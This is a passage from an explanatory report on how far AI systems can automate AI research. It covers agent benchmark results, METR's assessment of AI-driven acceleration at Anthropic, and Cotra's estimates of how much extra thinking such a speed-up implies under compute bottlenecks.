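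Follow-up tests suggest that a lack of ideas wasn't the models' only limitation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and appeared to remember the human paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Even when the models knew the insight, they had to implement it well and recognise that it was worth pursuing. This is only one task, however, and the newer models did better than the older ones.

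Kirgis and colleagues tested a wider kind of research in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are too few to give a success rate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two cases, argues that benchmarks with easily checked answers miss much of what research involves.

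OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) examines the smaller jobs that make up a research project. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their October success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

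People had chosen and assigned these tasks, so the figures mostly measure execution. Small gains in execution can compound quickly. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, a 23% success rate per task gives less than one chance in a thousand of finishing, and a 46% rate gives about one in fifty.

Tests of judgement give mixed results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of the decisions that AI and human researchers made during AI research. The AI's decision was better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up may be easier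 than thinking of a project worth doing.

Humans and AI systems have both contributed to the public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026), notes that Muon, a new method people devised for adjusting the model's parameters, cut training time by 21%. Four recent improvements came with help from AI systems. In a separate task, an AI method made a piece of graphics-processor code over 15% faster than the best human version. Experts said the AI method used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better.

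Such contests suit AI because feedback is fast and clear. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models at a similar contest. Some attempts lasted eight days. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods found this way would work in larger models. An AI system that does research using only small, quick experiments may therefore miss the scale-dependent improvements that would help its owner most.

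### Faster research with people still involved

Companies can benefit from automating only part of their research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. By November, its median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI is already using hardware to do research work, although people still decide the purpose of most of that work.

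The best evidence that AI affects overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports METR's conclusion that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated the effect of AI from that of extra compute or staff.

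If AI did double the pace, it must have helped the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because capability also depends on training compute, which AI research doesn't speed up directly. If thinking and experiments matter equally and $\rho$ is 0, that requires four to nine times as much thinking, the square of the speed-up. Ideas have also been getting harder to find at the new pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

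If $\rho$ were −1, no amount of thinking could more than double the pace of software progress, so a two- to threefold increase would rule out the most pessimistic estimates of the compute bottleneck drawn from the wider economy. It wouldn't distinguish between the less pessimistic ones. Ten times the thinking would multiply the pace by 2.4 if $\rho$ is −0.4 and by 3.2 if $\rho$ is 0. Both figures fit METR's wide range, even though more thinking could raise the pace at most about sixfold in the first case and without limit in the second.

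Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will keep taking over more of the researchers' work, including the parts that agents have done badly when left alone. Suppose a researcher spends nine-tenths of the week writing code and running experiments, and a tenth deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI did the coding and experiments instantly, the researcher would get through ten times as much work, without AI contributing any insight. For a hundredfold increase, AI would also have to take over nine-tenths of the deciding and interpreting.
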